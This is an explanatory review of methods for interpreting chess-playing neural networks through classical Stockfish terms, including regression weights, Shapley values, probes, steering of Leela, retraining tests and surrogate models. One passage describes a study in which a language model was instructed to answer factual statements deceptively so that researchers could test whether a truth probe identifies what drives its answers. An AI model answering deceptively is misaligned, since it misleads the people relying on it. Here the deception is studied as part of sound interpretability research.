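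The figure measures only what one weighted sum of the terms can explain. The network switches between its eight stacks of layers as pieces leave the board, whereas the regression used the same thirteen weights for the whole game. If mobility raised the network's evaluation a lot in the middlegame and hardly at all in the endgame, a single weight would be wrong in both phases. A more flexible model with the same thirteen inputs might explain more. But the network may also respond to things that none of the terms measure, and no model with only these inputs would capture them.

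The researchers' piece values show that weights can change with the phase of the game. They fitted each evaluator's score to the differences in piece counts, as McGrath and colleagues had done for AlphaZero. Over the whole sample, both evaluators' piece values were close to the textbook ones, and the classical evaluator's were slightly higher than the network's for every piece except the pawn. When they fitted the phases separately, these pieces became worth fewer pawns as the board emptied. Least squares gave slightly lower piece values than absolute error, but the comparison between the evaluators was the same.

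In another regression, they added simpler features, such as whether a side has two bishops or doubled pawns. Other things being equal, the network's score for a side was higher if it had the bishop pair, connected rooks or control of an open file, or if its opponent had doubled pawns. Overlapping features make the weights hard to interpret, so for this fit they replaced the classical material term with piece counts and left out imbalance, which already contains a bonus for the bishop pair.

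### Dividing the credit between terms

The weights showed that the two evaluators differed most on winnable, space and king safety, and that the network gave all three less weight. Pálsson and Björnsson point out that the weights do not show how much each term matters to the final score. To measure that, they used *Shapley values*, a game theory method for dividing a joint payoff among the members of a team. Here the members are the terms and the payoff is r².

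Suppose material alone gives an r² of 0.40, mobility alone gives 0.20, and the two together give 0.50. If material enters the model first, it adds 0.40 and mobility adds 0.10. If mobility enters first, it adds 0.20 and material adds 0.30. A Shapley value is a term's average contribution over all possible orders, so material gets 0.35 and mobility 0.15. In general, the share of term i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ r²(S with i) − r²(S) ],

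where n is the number of terms, the sum runs over every set S of the other terms, and |S| is the number of terms in S. Thirteen terms can enter in more than six billion orders, so Pálsson and Björnsson estimated the averages from a sample of orders.

| Term | Share of r², network | Share of r², classical | Network share as % of its column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 | 55.0 |
| Winnable | 0.187 | 0.147 | 25.0 |
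| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 | 7.3 |
| Imbalance | 0.040 | 0.076 | 5.3 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 | 3.1 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 | 2.5 |
| Other seven terms | 0.013 | 0.038 | 1.7 |
| Sum | 0.749 | 1.000 | |

Shapley values must add up to the r² of the full model, as 0.35 and 0.15 add up to 0.50 in the example. The classical column adds up to 1.000, which matches its r² of 0.999 apart from rounding. The network column adds up to 0.749, but the paper gives an r² of 0.497 for the network. Sampling the orders is unlikely to be the cause, because the contributions within any one order add up to the full r² exactly. The two figures probably come from different fits, perhaps on different positions or with scores on a different scale. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Pálsson's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, reprints the paper and repeats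 both the table and the figure of about half. The thesis links to public code, and somebody could settle the matter with an exact calculation, which would take only 8,192 small regressions, one for each possible set of terms.

Until then, the sizes of the network's shares are uncertain, and their proportions are a safer guide. The last column of the table gives those proportions, and they change one of the paper's conclusions. Material accounts for nearly the same proportion of what the terms explain about the network (55 percent) as of what they explain about the classical score (57 percent), whereas Pálsson and Björnsson write that the network puts less weight on material than the classical evaluator. Mobility's proportion is also about the same for both. King safety's proportion is still much lower for the network, at 2.5 percent compared with 8.6, while winnable's is higher, at 25 percent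 compared with 14.7.

Winnable is odd because it has a smaller weight in the network than in the classical evaluator but a larger share of r². For a term that is uncorrelated with the others, the share equals w² × Var(c) / Var(y), so it depends on the variance of the evaluator's scores as well as on the weight. With a weight of 0.8 instead of 1 and scores with half the variance, the share would rise by 28 percent. Winnable is also substantially correlated with the other terms, because it depends on their running total. Its sign depends on which side is ahead, so it can serve in the regression as a rough indicator of who is winning. Its large share is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned the classical rules about endgames that are hard to win.

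### When two features overlap

Most chess terms are correlated, since a side with more pieces tends to have more mobility, threats and space. This correlation can affect the weights, as in the following small example with invented numbers. In these four positions, the space term is exactly half the mobility term.

| Position | Mobility | Space | Network score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.2 |
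| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3.9 |
| 3 | −2 | −1 | −2.2 |
| 4 | −4 | −2 | −3.9 |

A weight of 1 on mobility and 0 on space predicts scores of 2, 4, −2 and −4, for an r² of 0.998. Weights of 0 on mobility and 2 on space, or 0.5 on mobility and 1 on space, give the same four predictions, so the data provide no basis for choosing among the three fits. A researcher who got the first one might conclude that the network ignores space, but a network that measured only space could have produced the same scores.

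In practice two terms are never tied this exactly, so least squares returns a single answer, but it can be unstable. If the space term in position 1 is 1.1 instead of 1, the best weights become −0.55 for mobility and 3.08 for space. If it is 0.9, they become 2.52 and −3.08. The r² is 0.999 in both cases, so a difference of 0.2 pawns in one entry reverses the sign of both weights while barely affecting the quality of the fit.

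A larger sample makes the estimated weights much more precise. If two terms have correlation ρ, the variance of their estimated weights is 1/(1 − ρ²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. That is about 5 times for a correlation of 0.9 and 50 times for 0.99. With 100,000 positions, even a fifty-fold increase may leave the weights fairly precise. But a precise weight can still mislead if the network computes something that neither term measures well.

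Suppose a network scores positions only by how much danger the kings are in, and measures this danger perfectly. The old king-safety term measures the same danger, but with an error whose variance equals that of the danger itself. The old threats term also happens to track the danger, with a quarter of that error variance, and the two errors are independent. A regression on an unlimited number of positions then gives king safety a weight of 0.17 and threats a weight of 0.67, with an r² of 0.83. The low weight on king safety is accurate, but the network scores nothing except king danger, so the weight doesn't show that king safety matters little to its output. If the researcher dropped threats from the regression, the weight on king safety would rise to 0.5 without any change in the network.

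A low weight shows that a formula adds little to the prediction once the other terms are in the model. It can mean that the network ignores what the formula measures, that another term captures the same information, or that the formula measures it poorly. Pálsson and Björnsson choose the last explanation for king safety, carefully saying only that king safety as the classical model computes it is of little use to the network. The regression supports that claim. Their further suggestion, that the network has found a better way to judge king safety, rests on particular positions where the evaluators disagree.

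Shapley values reduce the instability but can mislead in the opposite direction. In the example with four positions, mobility and space would each receive half of the r², or 0.499, even if the network used only one of them. A feature can therefore receive a large share just because it resembles one the network uses. Leaving out overlapping features, as Pálsson and Björnsson did in one of their regressions, has a similar drawback, because the remaining features get the credit for the dropped ones.

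Other data can often separate the candidates. In a fifth position with mobility at 2 and space at −1, the three equally good fits would predict 2, −2 and 0, so the network's score would show which one matches best. When ordinary games don't supply such positions, composed ones can. A researcher can also compare r² with and without a term, and should report the correlations between terms alongside the weights. Pálsson's thesis describes a more direct test, in which a network trained on data that leaves out a concept, such as having a pair of bishops, plays against a network trained with the concept included. The loss in playing strength measures how much the concept matters, though only for networks that a researcher can retrain.

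### Newer engines

Both studies describe systems that are now old. The AlphaZero network dates from the late 2010s, and Stockfish 14.1 from 2021. Stockfish has had several major versions since then, and its network has gained the threat inputs. The weight on the classical threats term, among others, could be quite different today.

Nobody appears to have published the same thirteen-term fit for a network from 2025 or 2026, although it would take little effort. Researchers still use the old terms for other purposes. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) uses Stockfish 8's terms to describe the moves that different layers of a Leela network favour, and notes that no newer readable evaluation exists. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) uses ten Stockfish terms only to describe the positions in which its system intervenes to help a human player.

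The closest recent work is *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, in which Press and Golubev (2026) fit a linear model to Stockfish 18's evaluations. They asked language models to write new features rather than taking them from an old engine. Each feature is a short program that returns true or false for a position. They kept a feature if it was true more often in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones, by more than one percentage point. For example, "The player to move is ahead in material" was true in 61.5 percent of the winning positions and 5.5 percent of the losing ones.

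They also rejected a new feature if more than 70 percent of the winning positions that had it also had an existing feature. The exception was a new feature that separated winning from losing positions better, which replaced the existing one. This rule removes near-duplicates, but features can still be substantially correlated below the threshold. It can also discard the more useful of two features. In one run, a feature about centralised queens replaced an overlapping one, and the set's average score on unseen positions fell from 19.1 to 17.5 percent.

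Press and Golubev then drew many sets of ten features and fitted a weight for each feature to Stockfish's evaluations. They tested each model on pairs of continuations, one starting with Stockfish's best move and the other with a weaker move, and counted how often the model scored the better continuation higher. The better a set's features had separated good from bad continuations in unseen positions, the more often its model's ranking tended to match Stockfish's, with a correlation of 0.66. This test measures ranking, so its results can't be compared with the 0.497 figure. The fitting data also excluded all positions within 1.25 pawns of equality, where players most need an explanation.

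Tang and colleagues returned to piece values, using Stockfish 17. As Stockfish's old "eval" command did, they valued a piece by removing it and scoring the position again. This measures the effect of a change instead of inferring it from correlations. Their scores include a search to depth 20, so they describe the whole engine and not just its network. They collected about 12 million piece values from grandmaster games played in 2023, then trained a small network to predict each value from the piece's type, colour and square, much the same information that the classical material term used. Its predictions were off by 0.78 pawns on average. A second model that also received a summary of the whole board reduced the error to 0.65 pawns. A single fitted weight for the knight therefore averages over values that differ widely between positions, and much of that variation depends on the other pieces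 on the board.

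## Finding the old features inside the new network

Probing predicts an old feature from the network's activations, the reverse of output regression. A probe helps to interpret a low regression weight, such as the one on king safety, because it tests whether the classical score can be read from the activations, regardless of its effect on the output. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) takes its names for the two directions from neuroscience, where an encoder predicts activity from features and a decoder predicts features from activity. Chess researchers have mostly used decoders.

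### A probe for AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero for Stockfish 8's terms and for 116 features of their own, such as forks, pins and contested files. AlphaZero's network passes a position through 20 blocks of layers, and each block outputs 16,384 numbers, 256 for each square of the board. For one block, the probe is

ĉ(s) = b + w₁z₁(s) + … + w₁₆₃₈₄z₁₆₃₈₄(s),

where each z is an activation and ĉ is the predicted value of the old feature c. The researchers chose the weights that minimise

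(1/N) Σ(c − ĉ)² + λ(Σ|wᵢ| + |b|).

The first part is the average squared error over N positions. The second penalizes large weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero and makes the probe *sparse*, meaning that it reads only a small fraction of the activations. Without the penalty, a probe with 16,384 weights could easily fit chance patterns in the sample. The researchers set the penalty's strength, λ, by trying three values on separate positions.

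For each continuous feature, they again used 100,000 positions from human games for training and 30,000 for testing. The score is again r², which now measures the share of variance in the old feature that the activations account for. They repeated the fit for every block and for many checkpoints, copies of the network saved during training. Because they used the same positions and fitting procedure each time, any change in r² between checkpoints had to come from the network.

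One control was a probe on the raw input. Every classical term is a fixed function of the position, which is the network's input, so a layer can make information about the term easier to extract but cannot add to what the input already contains.

Suppose one input records whether a white rook stands on a1 and another whether a black queen stands on a8. Each is true in half of the positions, independently of the other, and the squares between them are always empty. The rook attacks the queen only when both inputs are true. The best weighted sum for predicting an attack gives each input a weight of 0.5 and subtracts 0.25. It equals 0.75 when there is an attack and either 0.25 or −0.25 when there is none, so its r² is 0.67. Suppose the first layer also has a unit that adds the two inputs, subtracts 1 and replaces any negative result with 0. That unit equals 1 when there is an attack and 0 otherwise,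 so a probe on this layer has an r² of 1. The r² rises from 0.67 to 1 because the layer has combined the two inputs, even though it has added no information.

For the other control, the researchers replaced the old feature with a random number for each position. If a probe could predict those numbers too, a high score on mobility would show only that a probe can distinguish arbitrary positions by their activations.

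The example also shows why they kept the probe simple. A powerful probe could work out the attack from the raw input by itself, so nobody could infer from its success what the network had computed.

### Which features appear, and where

Early in training, probes could recover very little of Stockfish 8's total score. Their accuracy began to climb after 16,000 steps and levelled off at about 128,000. From 64,000 steps onwards, probes after ten blocks had an r² above 0.75. Material dominates the total, however, which makes this agreement less impressive than it looks. Material accounted for 57 percent of the variance in Stockfish 14.1's classical score, so a good material count alone could bring r² much of the way to 0.75.

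More specific features are better evidence of what the network computes. Probes predicted with high accuracy whether the opponent could capture the queen, and their accuracy in detecting the opponent's mate threats rose throughout the network. A mate threat depends on many squares at once, so a sparse weighted sum of the raw input is unlikely to capture it. McGrath and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's network looks at least one move ahead, at the opponent's replies as well as its own moves.

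In well-trained networks, by contrast, probes for Stockfish's threats and imbalance terms did best at an early block and much worse at later blocks. The researchers suggest that later layers use this information and then discard it, or store it in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover. They think both terms are probably intermediate steps that do not feed directly into the final evaluation.

When a linear probe's score falls, the network may still hold the information in a different format. In a later experiment, Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. It compressed 768 facts about the board into 32 numbers and still reconstructed 99.7 percent of the facts correctly. As training went on, a linear probe on the 32 numbers became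 worse at telling whether White had a queen, even though the reconstruction, which was computed only from those numbers, kept that fact intact. A small neural network used as a probe tracked the information more accurately. The effect may be weaker in AlphaZero, whose blocks hold far more than 32 numbers, but the linear scores alone cannot rule it out.

The probes failed on some features. They did poorly at every block on the number of pawns on the same colour of square as a bishop, and their scores for a few other features stayed near zero throughout. Most of the failures involved pawns. McGrath and colleagues suspect the sparsity penalty caused these failures, since a feature that depends on many pawns needs many nonzero weights.

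The results for piece counts support that suspicion. Probes could easily read each side's piece count from the raw input, but not the difference between the two. A difference of two weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so a probe without the penalty would have read the difference just as easily. The difference became readable only in the trained network, and more so in deeper layers, which suggests that the network had gathered it into a few activations. The penalty therefore makes the probe sensitive to how compactly the network stores a feature, but it also makes a score near zero poor evidence that the feature is missing.

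### Probes in Stockfish's own network

In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson probed Stockfish 14.1's network at the encoded input and after the first hidden layer. They did not probe deeper layers because the network then splits into its eight stacks. Their probe used ridge regression, which penalises the squared weights and so shrinks them without setting most to zero.

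Every classical term was more readable after the first layer than at the input. The score for winnable rose more than fourfold, while the score for space barely changed. Pálsson and Björnsson connect this difference with the terms' importance in the output regression, where winnable came second and space, they write, came last. In their table, though, the queens, pawns and knights terms had even smaller shares than space. Winnable also partly indicates which side is ahead, so a network that had only become better at identifying the winning side would also make winnable more readable.

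The gain could have more than one cause. A weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum of the inputs, so the first layer can help an ideal linear probe only by clipping its sums. A real probe can also benefit because the layer reduces tens of thousands of mostly inactive inputs to far fewer numbers, which makes the probe's weights easier to estimate from 100,000 positions. A probe on a layer of the same size with random weights would help separate this effect from the effect of what the layer learned.

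The "winnable" and "passed pawns" features became easier to read from the network as pieces left the board, while material was easy to read throughout the game. King safety and threats generally matched the network poorly. Pálsson and Björnsson take the poor match for king safety as a further sign that the network measures danger to the king in its own way.

### Decodable, represented and used

The argument about king safety depends on whether a feature is decodable, represented or used, which we can't tell apart from a probe score alone. A feature is *decodable* if a specified kind of probe can predict it on new positions. The network *represents* the feature if some internal quantity tracks the feature itself and not just something that usually accompanies it. The network *uses* the feature if changing that quantity changes the output.

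Probe accuracy is direct evidence only that a feature is decodable. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls the disconnect between the probe and the original model a main limitation of the method, because a probe can reveal a correlation without showing whether the model uses the property in its predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also treats decodability as a coarse, correlational finding.

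A network may not represent a feature that a probe can decode from it, because the probe may have found a confounder that correlates with the feature. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether a probe has found the feature itself or a confounder, and testing the probe on new positions from similar games does not help.

A network can also represent what a feature was meant to measure and still get a low probe score. In the earlier invented example, the network measures king danger perfectly, while the classical king-safety score adds an error of the same variance. The best possible prediction of the classical score from the network's measure has an r² of only 0.5, because the network doesn't reproduce the formula's error. Stockfish's network could therefore judge attacks well and still match the classical king-safety score poorly, but a network that measured king danger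 badly could get the same r².

An experimenter has to intervene to show that a network uses a feature. The intervention is usually on the activations, because changing the position changes other features too. Belinkov describes a method in which researchers train a linear probe for a property, remove the direction it found, and repeat with new probes. They then measure how much worse the model does at its original task. Researchers who applied this method to language models found that the models don't always use the features that probes detect accurately.

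*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) calls for the interventions in such a test to be both complete, removing or altering the whole of the target property, and selective, leaving other properties alone. Pálsson and Björnsson note that later layers can recover some of what the removal method takes out, so that method can be incomplete. McGrath and colleagues worry that an edit may push the activations so far from their normal range that the rest of the network produces nonsense.

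Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They instructed the model to answer deceptively when judging factual statements "True" or "False". They started from an existing linear probe for truth and used a sparse autoencoder to divide the activations at one layer into 16,384 components, few of which are active at once. They ranked the components by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights, and separately by how much small changes in each affected the model's choice of answer. The top hundred components in each ranking had only 12 in common, though chance would have produced fewer than one.

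They then removed components and counted how many answers changed. Removing components near the top of both rankings changed between 13 and 27 percent of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing the same number of components that ranked high only for the probe changed 6 percent, and removing random ones changed 1 percent. The model still always answered "True" or "False", so the edits had not just broken it. The difference was smaller when they ranked the components on half of the statements and tested on the other half. Removing the shared components then changed 12.2 percent of the answers, and removing those that ranked high only for the probe changed 8.5 percent. The probe's largest weights are therefore a poor guide to what drives the answers, though much better than chance.

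Even a clean intervention gives only a partial explanation because, as *Probing artificial neural networks* points out, establishing a feature's causal role does not reveal the mechanism that processes it.

### Readable features and playing strength

The retraining test in Pálsson's thesis measures how much a feature matters to playing strength. In their 2024 study, Pálsson and Björnsson ran it on the network from Stockfish 15.1. For each of six features, they removed every position with that feature from the training data, trained a new network on the rest, and had it play 9,000 games against a network trained on all the data.

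| Feature missing from the training data | Elo lost |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Only one side has a pair of bishops | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

The researchers invented the last feature because they expected it to be irrelevant. The retrained networks also changed as one would expect. The network that had never seen only one side with a pair of bishops undervalued the second bishop, and the one that had never seen a queen advantage valued the queen about half a pawn lower.

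They then probed the regular network for the same six features, using a linear probe, decision trees and a small neural network. Accuracy was highest for the queen advantage and lowest for the five dark-square pawns. Across the six features, the correlation between accuracy and Elo loss was 0.69 for the linear probe, 0.68 for the trees and 0.73 for the small neural network. But accuracy was nearly identical for the bishop pair and the knight pair, even though losing the bishop-pair feature lowered the engine's Elo by about twice as much.

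On the retrained networks, probe accuracy hardly fell for the less important features, so probes could still read features that were absent from a network's training. But accuracy dropped noticeably for the queen advantage and the bishop pair. The size of the drop correlated with the Elo loss at 0.83 for the linear probe and 0.92 for the neural network probe. Subtracting the accuracy on an untrained network, a common baseline, did not improve the correlation.

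Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that probe accuracy is only moderately related to importance and that the drop after retraining is a better guide. But with only six features, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5 percent level. The figures near 0.7 are therefore compatible with no relation, and the data can't firmly establish that 0.92 is better than 0.73. The pair of knights and the features that networks never saw in training are stronger evidence, because each is a direct example of a readable feature that matters little. Pálsson and Björnsson acknowledge that the Elo losses have a weakness too, because deleting positions with one feature also deletes whatever tends to come with it.

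### Steering Leela away from safe moves

Retraining takes a lot of computation and produces a different network from the one that needs explaining. Two studies of Leela Chess Zero intervened in the existing network instead. Leela's network has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. One of its outputs, the policy, gives each legal move a probability. Both studies looked mainly at the policy, without the search that normally accompanies it.

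Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, combined a probe with interventions. On puzzles with a single winning line, their probe predicted the player's second move, after the opponent's reply, with 92 percent accuracy. To test whether this information affected Leela's choice, they ran the network on a slightly altered position, copied the activations for one square into its run on the original position, and let the network finish. Copying the activations for the square where the second move would land had a large effect. In the tenth layer, the average effect was enough to lower a correct move's probability from 50 to 13 percent. Other squares had much smaller effects, except for the altered square and the one where the first move lands.

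In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Elias Sandmann, Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek studied puzzles where this look-ahead doesn't lead to the right move. They switched off the contributions of all layers after a certain point and used the final step to choose a move from what remained. In some puzzles, the winning move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the network's final output. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles" and repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on them. A probe could still read the later move in up to 79 percent of cases, and interventions on it still changed the probability of the correct first move. The network was therefore still using this information, but something else outweighed it.

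Most of the winning moves were sacrifices, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead, so the researchers suspected a preference for safety. They measured this preference with Stockfish 8's terms. For each layer, they calculated

Δc = Σ p(m) × [c(after m) − c(now)],

where the sum runs over the legal moves, p(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m, and c is a classical term from the mover's side. Suppose there are only two legal moves, one raising own king safety by 0.4 and the other lowering it by 0.6. A layer that gives them probabilities of 25 and 75 percent has a Δc of −0.35, and a later layer that gives them 80 and 20 percent has a Δc of 0.20. The later layer prefers safer moves, as Stockfish 8 defines safety. This calculation does not need a probe or require Leela to compute the term.

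The researchers averaged Δc over 10,000 positions from games between engines. Early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats and exposed the opponent's king. Later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

To test whether this shift caused the puzzles to be forgotten, they looked for a direction in the activations that controlled the shift. For each term and layer, they calculated how small changes in the activations would alter the whole network's Δc, and averaged the result over positions from ordinary games. They then added a multiple of this direction to the activations of every square, a method called *steering*. They chose the steering strength on half of a set of 10,000 general puzzles and measured its effect on the other half, repeating this for 200 random splits.

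Steering worked best when it weakened Leela's response to the opponent's threats at layer 13, just before the layer where most of the correct moves lost their lead. This raised the share of general puzzles solved from 88.6 to 92.4 percent. At one fixed strength, Leela solved 519 puzzles it had failed before and failed 129 it had solved before. Steering with that setting recovered 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles, none of which were used to choose the setting.

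The 71.7 percent may not be due entirely to the direction of the steering. Leela had failed every one of these puzzles by definition, so any disturbance large enough to change its choice could recover some of them. The researchers found that 50 random directions did substantially worse than their steering, but they made that comparison on the general puzzles rather than on these. The cross-validation is more persuasive. When the procedure could select any of the classical terms, it selected one of the four safety-related terms in all 200 splits, and the opponent's threats at layer 13 in 180 of them.

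A sacrifice nearly always leaves a piece open to capture, which Stockfish's threats term counts in the opponent's favour. Steering against that term might therefore only encourage sacrifices. The researchers tested a version of this objection by measuring how well each term separates captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves from other candidate moves. Terms that did this well also tended to steer well, with a correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. But three of the four safety-related terms steered clearly better than this correlation predicted, and the fourth, own king safety, did slightly better. The objection explains part of the effect but probably not all of it.

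The experiment is strong evidence that Leela's late layers contain an adjustable preference, that Stockfish's terms describe it fairly well, and that it makes Leela miss correct moves. It doesn't show that Leela computes Stockfish's threats formula. The steering direction comes from the effect of activations on Leela's choice of moves, and the researchers could calculate such a direction for any formula that varies from move to move. The layer where steering works also doesn't show where the preference is stored. Steering at layer 2 raised the solve rate almost as much, to 92.1 percent, but on the forgotten puzzles it recovered, about three quarters of the benefit appeared only in the final layer.

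### Whether the old engine's weakness matters

Stockfish 8 is far weaker than current engines. In an appendix, Sandmann and colleagues argue that its strength "does not matter here" because they use its terms as readable functions of the position, not to judge which side is better. They chose this version to keep their results comparable with McGrath and colleagues' work and with *Game Changer*, Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan's well-known book on AlphaZero's games.

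This argument is right about measurement. Stockfish 8's threats term has a definite value in every position, and a change in Leela's average preference for it is a fact about Leela, however badly that engine plays.

Strength matters more when the researchers call what the formula measures "safety". Pálsson and Björnsson found that the classical evaluator in Stockfish 14.1 often overestimated the danger from an immediate rook or queen attack on the king. If Stockfish 8 shares this fault, a layer that correctly rates such an attack as harmless will score poorly on the king-safety term. The researchers would then have measured a real preference but given it the wrong name. Sandmann and colleagues reduce this risk by using four terms that give consistent results, and they acknowledge that grouping them under "safety" was their own decision.

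The terms also combine recognising something with judging its value. The threats score, for example, gives each kind of attack a hand-tuned bonus. When their probes for threats did poorly, McGrath and colleagues could not tell whether AlphaZero had missed the attacks or merely valued them differently. But they could read more specific facts from the network, such as whether a queen was open to capture, so a difference in values is plausibly at least part of the explanation. Simple features like these are safer for naming what a network responds to, because they contain less of the old engine's judgment.

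The analysis also cannot find features that the old system lacks. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, object that studying a machine through human knowledge limits what people can discover about it. In Leela's case, the late layers might be responding to a feature that no Stockfish term measures but that overlaps with all four safety terms. Rerunning the analysis with Stockfish 14.1's versions of the terms would be an easy way to check whether the finding depends on one engine's formulas, but it would not find a feature that both versions lack.

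## Distilling the new system into a readable model

Unlike output regression and probes, a surrogate doesn't need a list of features taken from the old system. It can combine the successor's raw inputs, such as which piece stands on which square or how old a driver is, in whatever way fits best. *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020), a guide to explanation methods, describes this as an advantage because a reader can see how the inputs themselves relate to the network's output.

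A surrogate also has to meet a higher standard. An output regression with an r² of 0.5 still tells a player which terms tend to go with high scores. But a surrogate has to stand in for the whole system, so that someone who reads it can work out what the successor would do with any input in a stated range. Fitting one usually means choosing the model g that minimises

(1/N) Σ L(g(xᵢ), f(xᵢ)) + λ Ω(g),

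where f is the successor, L measures how badly the two outputs disagree on input xᵢ, and Ω is the surrogate's complexity, for example its number of rules. The constant λ sets how much fidelity to give up for simplicity.

In a toy problem with two inputs, Poyiadzi and colleagues fitted a decision tree with 7 leaves that matched the original model 92 percent of the time. Suppose a tree with 40 leaves matched it 97 percent of the time. Each tree's total is its rate of disagreement with the model plus λ times its number of leaves, and a lower total is better. If λ is 0.001, the small tree's total is 0.087 and the large tree's is 0.070, so the large tree is better. If λ is 0.003, the totals are 0.101 and 0.150, so the small tree is better. The choice of λ depends on how much a reader is willing to read, so data can't settle it. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale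 and colleagues, 2018) lists decision trees, rules and linear models as the forms that researchers generally accept as readable, but a tree with thousands of leaves is not readable in practice.

### Extracting a tree from a network

The best-known early method is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik introduced in the mid-1990s in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Its main idea is to use the network as an *oracle*, a source that labels any input on request. For the bank's loan model from the earlier example, it would work as follows.

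1. TREPAN runs the network on the training applications and uses the network's decisions as the labels, in place of what the borrowers went on to do.
2. It starts with a single leaf that contains every application.
3. It picks the leaf where a split promises the largest gain in fidelity. If 40 percent of applications reach a leaf and the tree disagrees with the network on a quarter of them, fixing that leaf could add 10 percentage points. A leaf that only 5 percent of applications reach could never add more than 5.
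4. If too few applications reach the chosen leaf, it makes up more and has the network label them.
5. It searches for the test that best separates the applications the network accepts from those it refuses. The test can take an "M-of-N" form, such as "at least two of these three: high income, five years in the same job, no missed payments".
6. It splits the leaf and returns to step 3, until no leaf needs splitting or the tree reaches a size limit.

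Step 4 matters because ordinary tree-building runs out of data. After six levels of even splits, a thousand applications leave only about 16 in each leaf, too few to choose another test reliably. *X-TREPAN* (2015), which extends the method, explains that if a node has fewer cases than a set minimum, the algorithm queries the oracle to make up the difference. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) notes that the original method handles only yes-or-no decisions. TREPAC, a recent descendant from *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024), adds a statistical guarantee on how closely the tree approximates the classifier.

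A system that chooses actions, such as a chess program choosing moves, creates a further difficulty because some mistakes cost much more than others. VIPER, from *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), deals with this by sampling the important situations more often. As *MAVIPER* (2022) restates it, the weight of a situation s is

V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the value the expert system expects from s and Q(s, a) is the value it expects after action a. If the expert expects 0.9 from a position but only 0.1 after the worst move, the weight is 0.8. If it expects 0.50 and the worst move still leaves 0.48, the weight is 0.02, and VIPER draws the first position forty times as often. The algorithm trains a tree on this sample, collects more situations with the expert's choices as labels, trains again, and keeps the best tree. The result is not always readable. *Interpretable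 and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that VIPER's trees can have so many nodes that people cannot do the computations themselves.

### Exact rules and their length

Some networks can be translated exactly into rules. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) relies on a common type of artificial neuron that outputs either a weighted sum of its inputs or zero. If the inputs are categories, the algorithm can list the combinations that switch each neuron on, then combine these lists layer by layer up to the output. In the paper's small example, a network with two hidden neurons judges whether a tomato is ripe from its colour and size. The algorithm reduces this network to the rule that a tomato is ripe if it is red and either medium or big.

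The lists grow quickly. For a network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, with nine inputs and hidden layers of six and three neurons, the exact list for a "yes" has 12,802 rules, while memorising every distinct "yes" case in the training data would need only 1,793. The list is long because each neuron divides the possible inputs into pieces, and the next layer needs rules for the overlaps between the pieces from all the neurons before it. The algorithm also lengthens the list, because it takes the inputs in a fixed order and so splits single rules into several. Keeping only the rules that apply to at least one training case leaves 553, with a fidelity of 99.2 percent on test data. That is still far too many for a person to hold in mind, and the network is tiny by modern standards.

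Lal and Mithal also ran a simple version of TREPAN, without the extra queries, which matched the network on 94.9 percent of the test cases. An ordinary decision tree fitted to people's real incomes, with no access to the network's outputs, matched the network on 94.1 percent. Two models that are both usually right will usually agree, so a fidelity figure means little without such a comparison.

The cases that the network gets wrong are a harder test, and they matter most to a developer looking for faults. On these cases, TREPAN's fidelity for the income network fell to 85.5 percent. For a network that rates cars, it fell from 95.1 to 38.5 percent, below the independent tree's 46.2 percent. The cars figures are shaky because they appear to come from only 13 errors, but fidelity fell on the errors in all four datasets that Lal and Mithal tried.

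### Insurance pricing

Insurance shows what happens when the readable model takes the form that the industry already used. Insurers commonly set prices with a generalised linear model, or GLM, in which the expected number of claims is a product:

expected claims = t × exp(β₀) × exp(β₁x₁) × … × exp(βₚxₚ).

Here t is the fraction of the year that the policy covers. If each x is a yes-or-no fact, then each factor after the first two is a surcharge or discount, and the insurer can file the whole model with a regulator as a table. The successor is a gradient boosting machine, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it.

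Henckaerts, Antonio and Côté (2020), in *When stakes are high*, propose a procedure called maidrr for turning a boosted model into a readable one. It first computes each input's *partial dependence*, the average prediction when everybody has the same value of that input. For age 20, the program sets every policyholder's age to 20, leaves the other inputs unchanged, runs the boosted model on all of them and averages the predictions. Repeating this for every age gives a curve of predicted risk against age.

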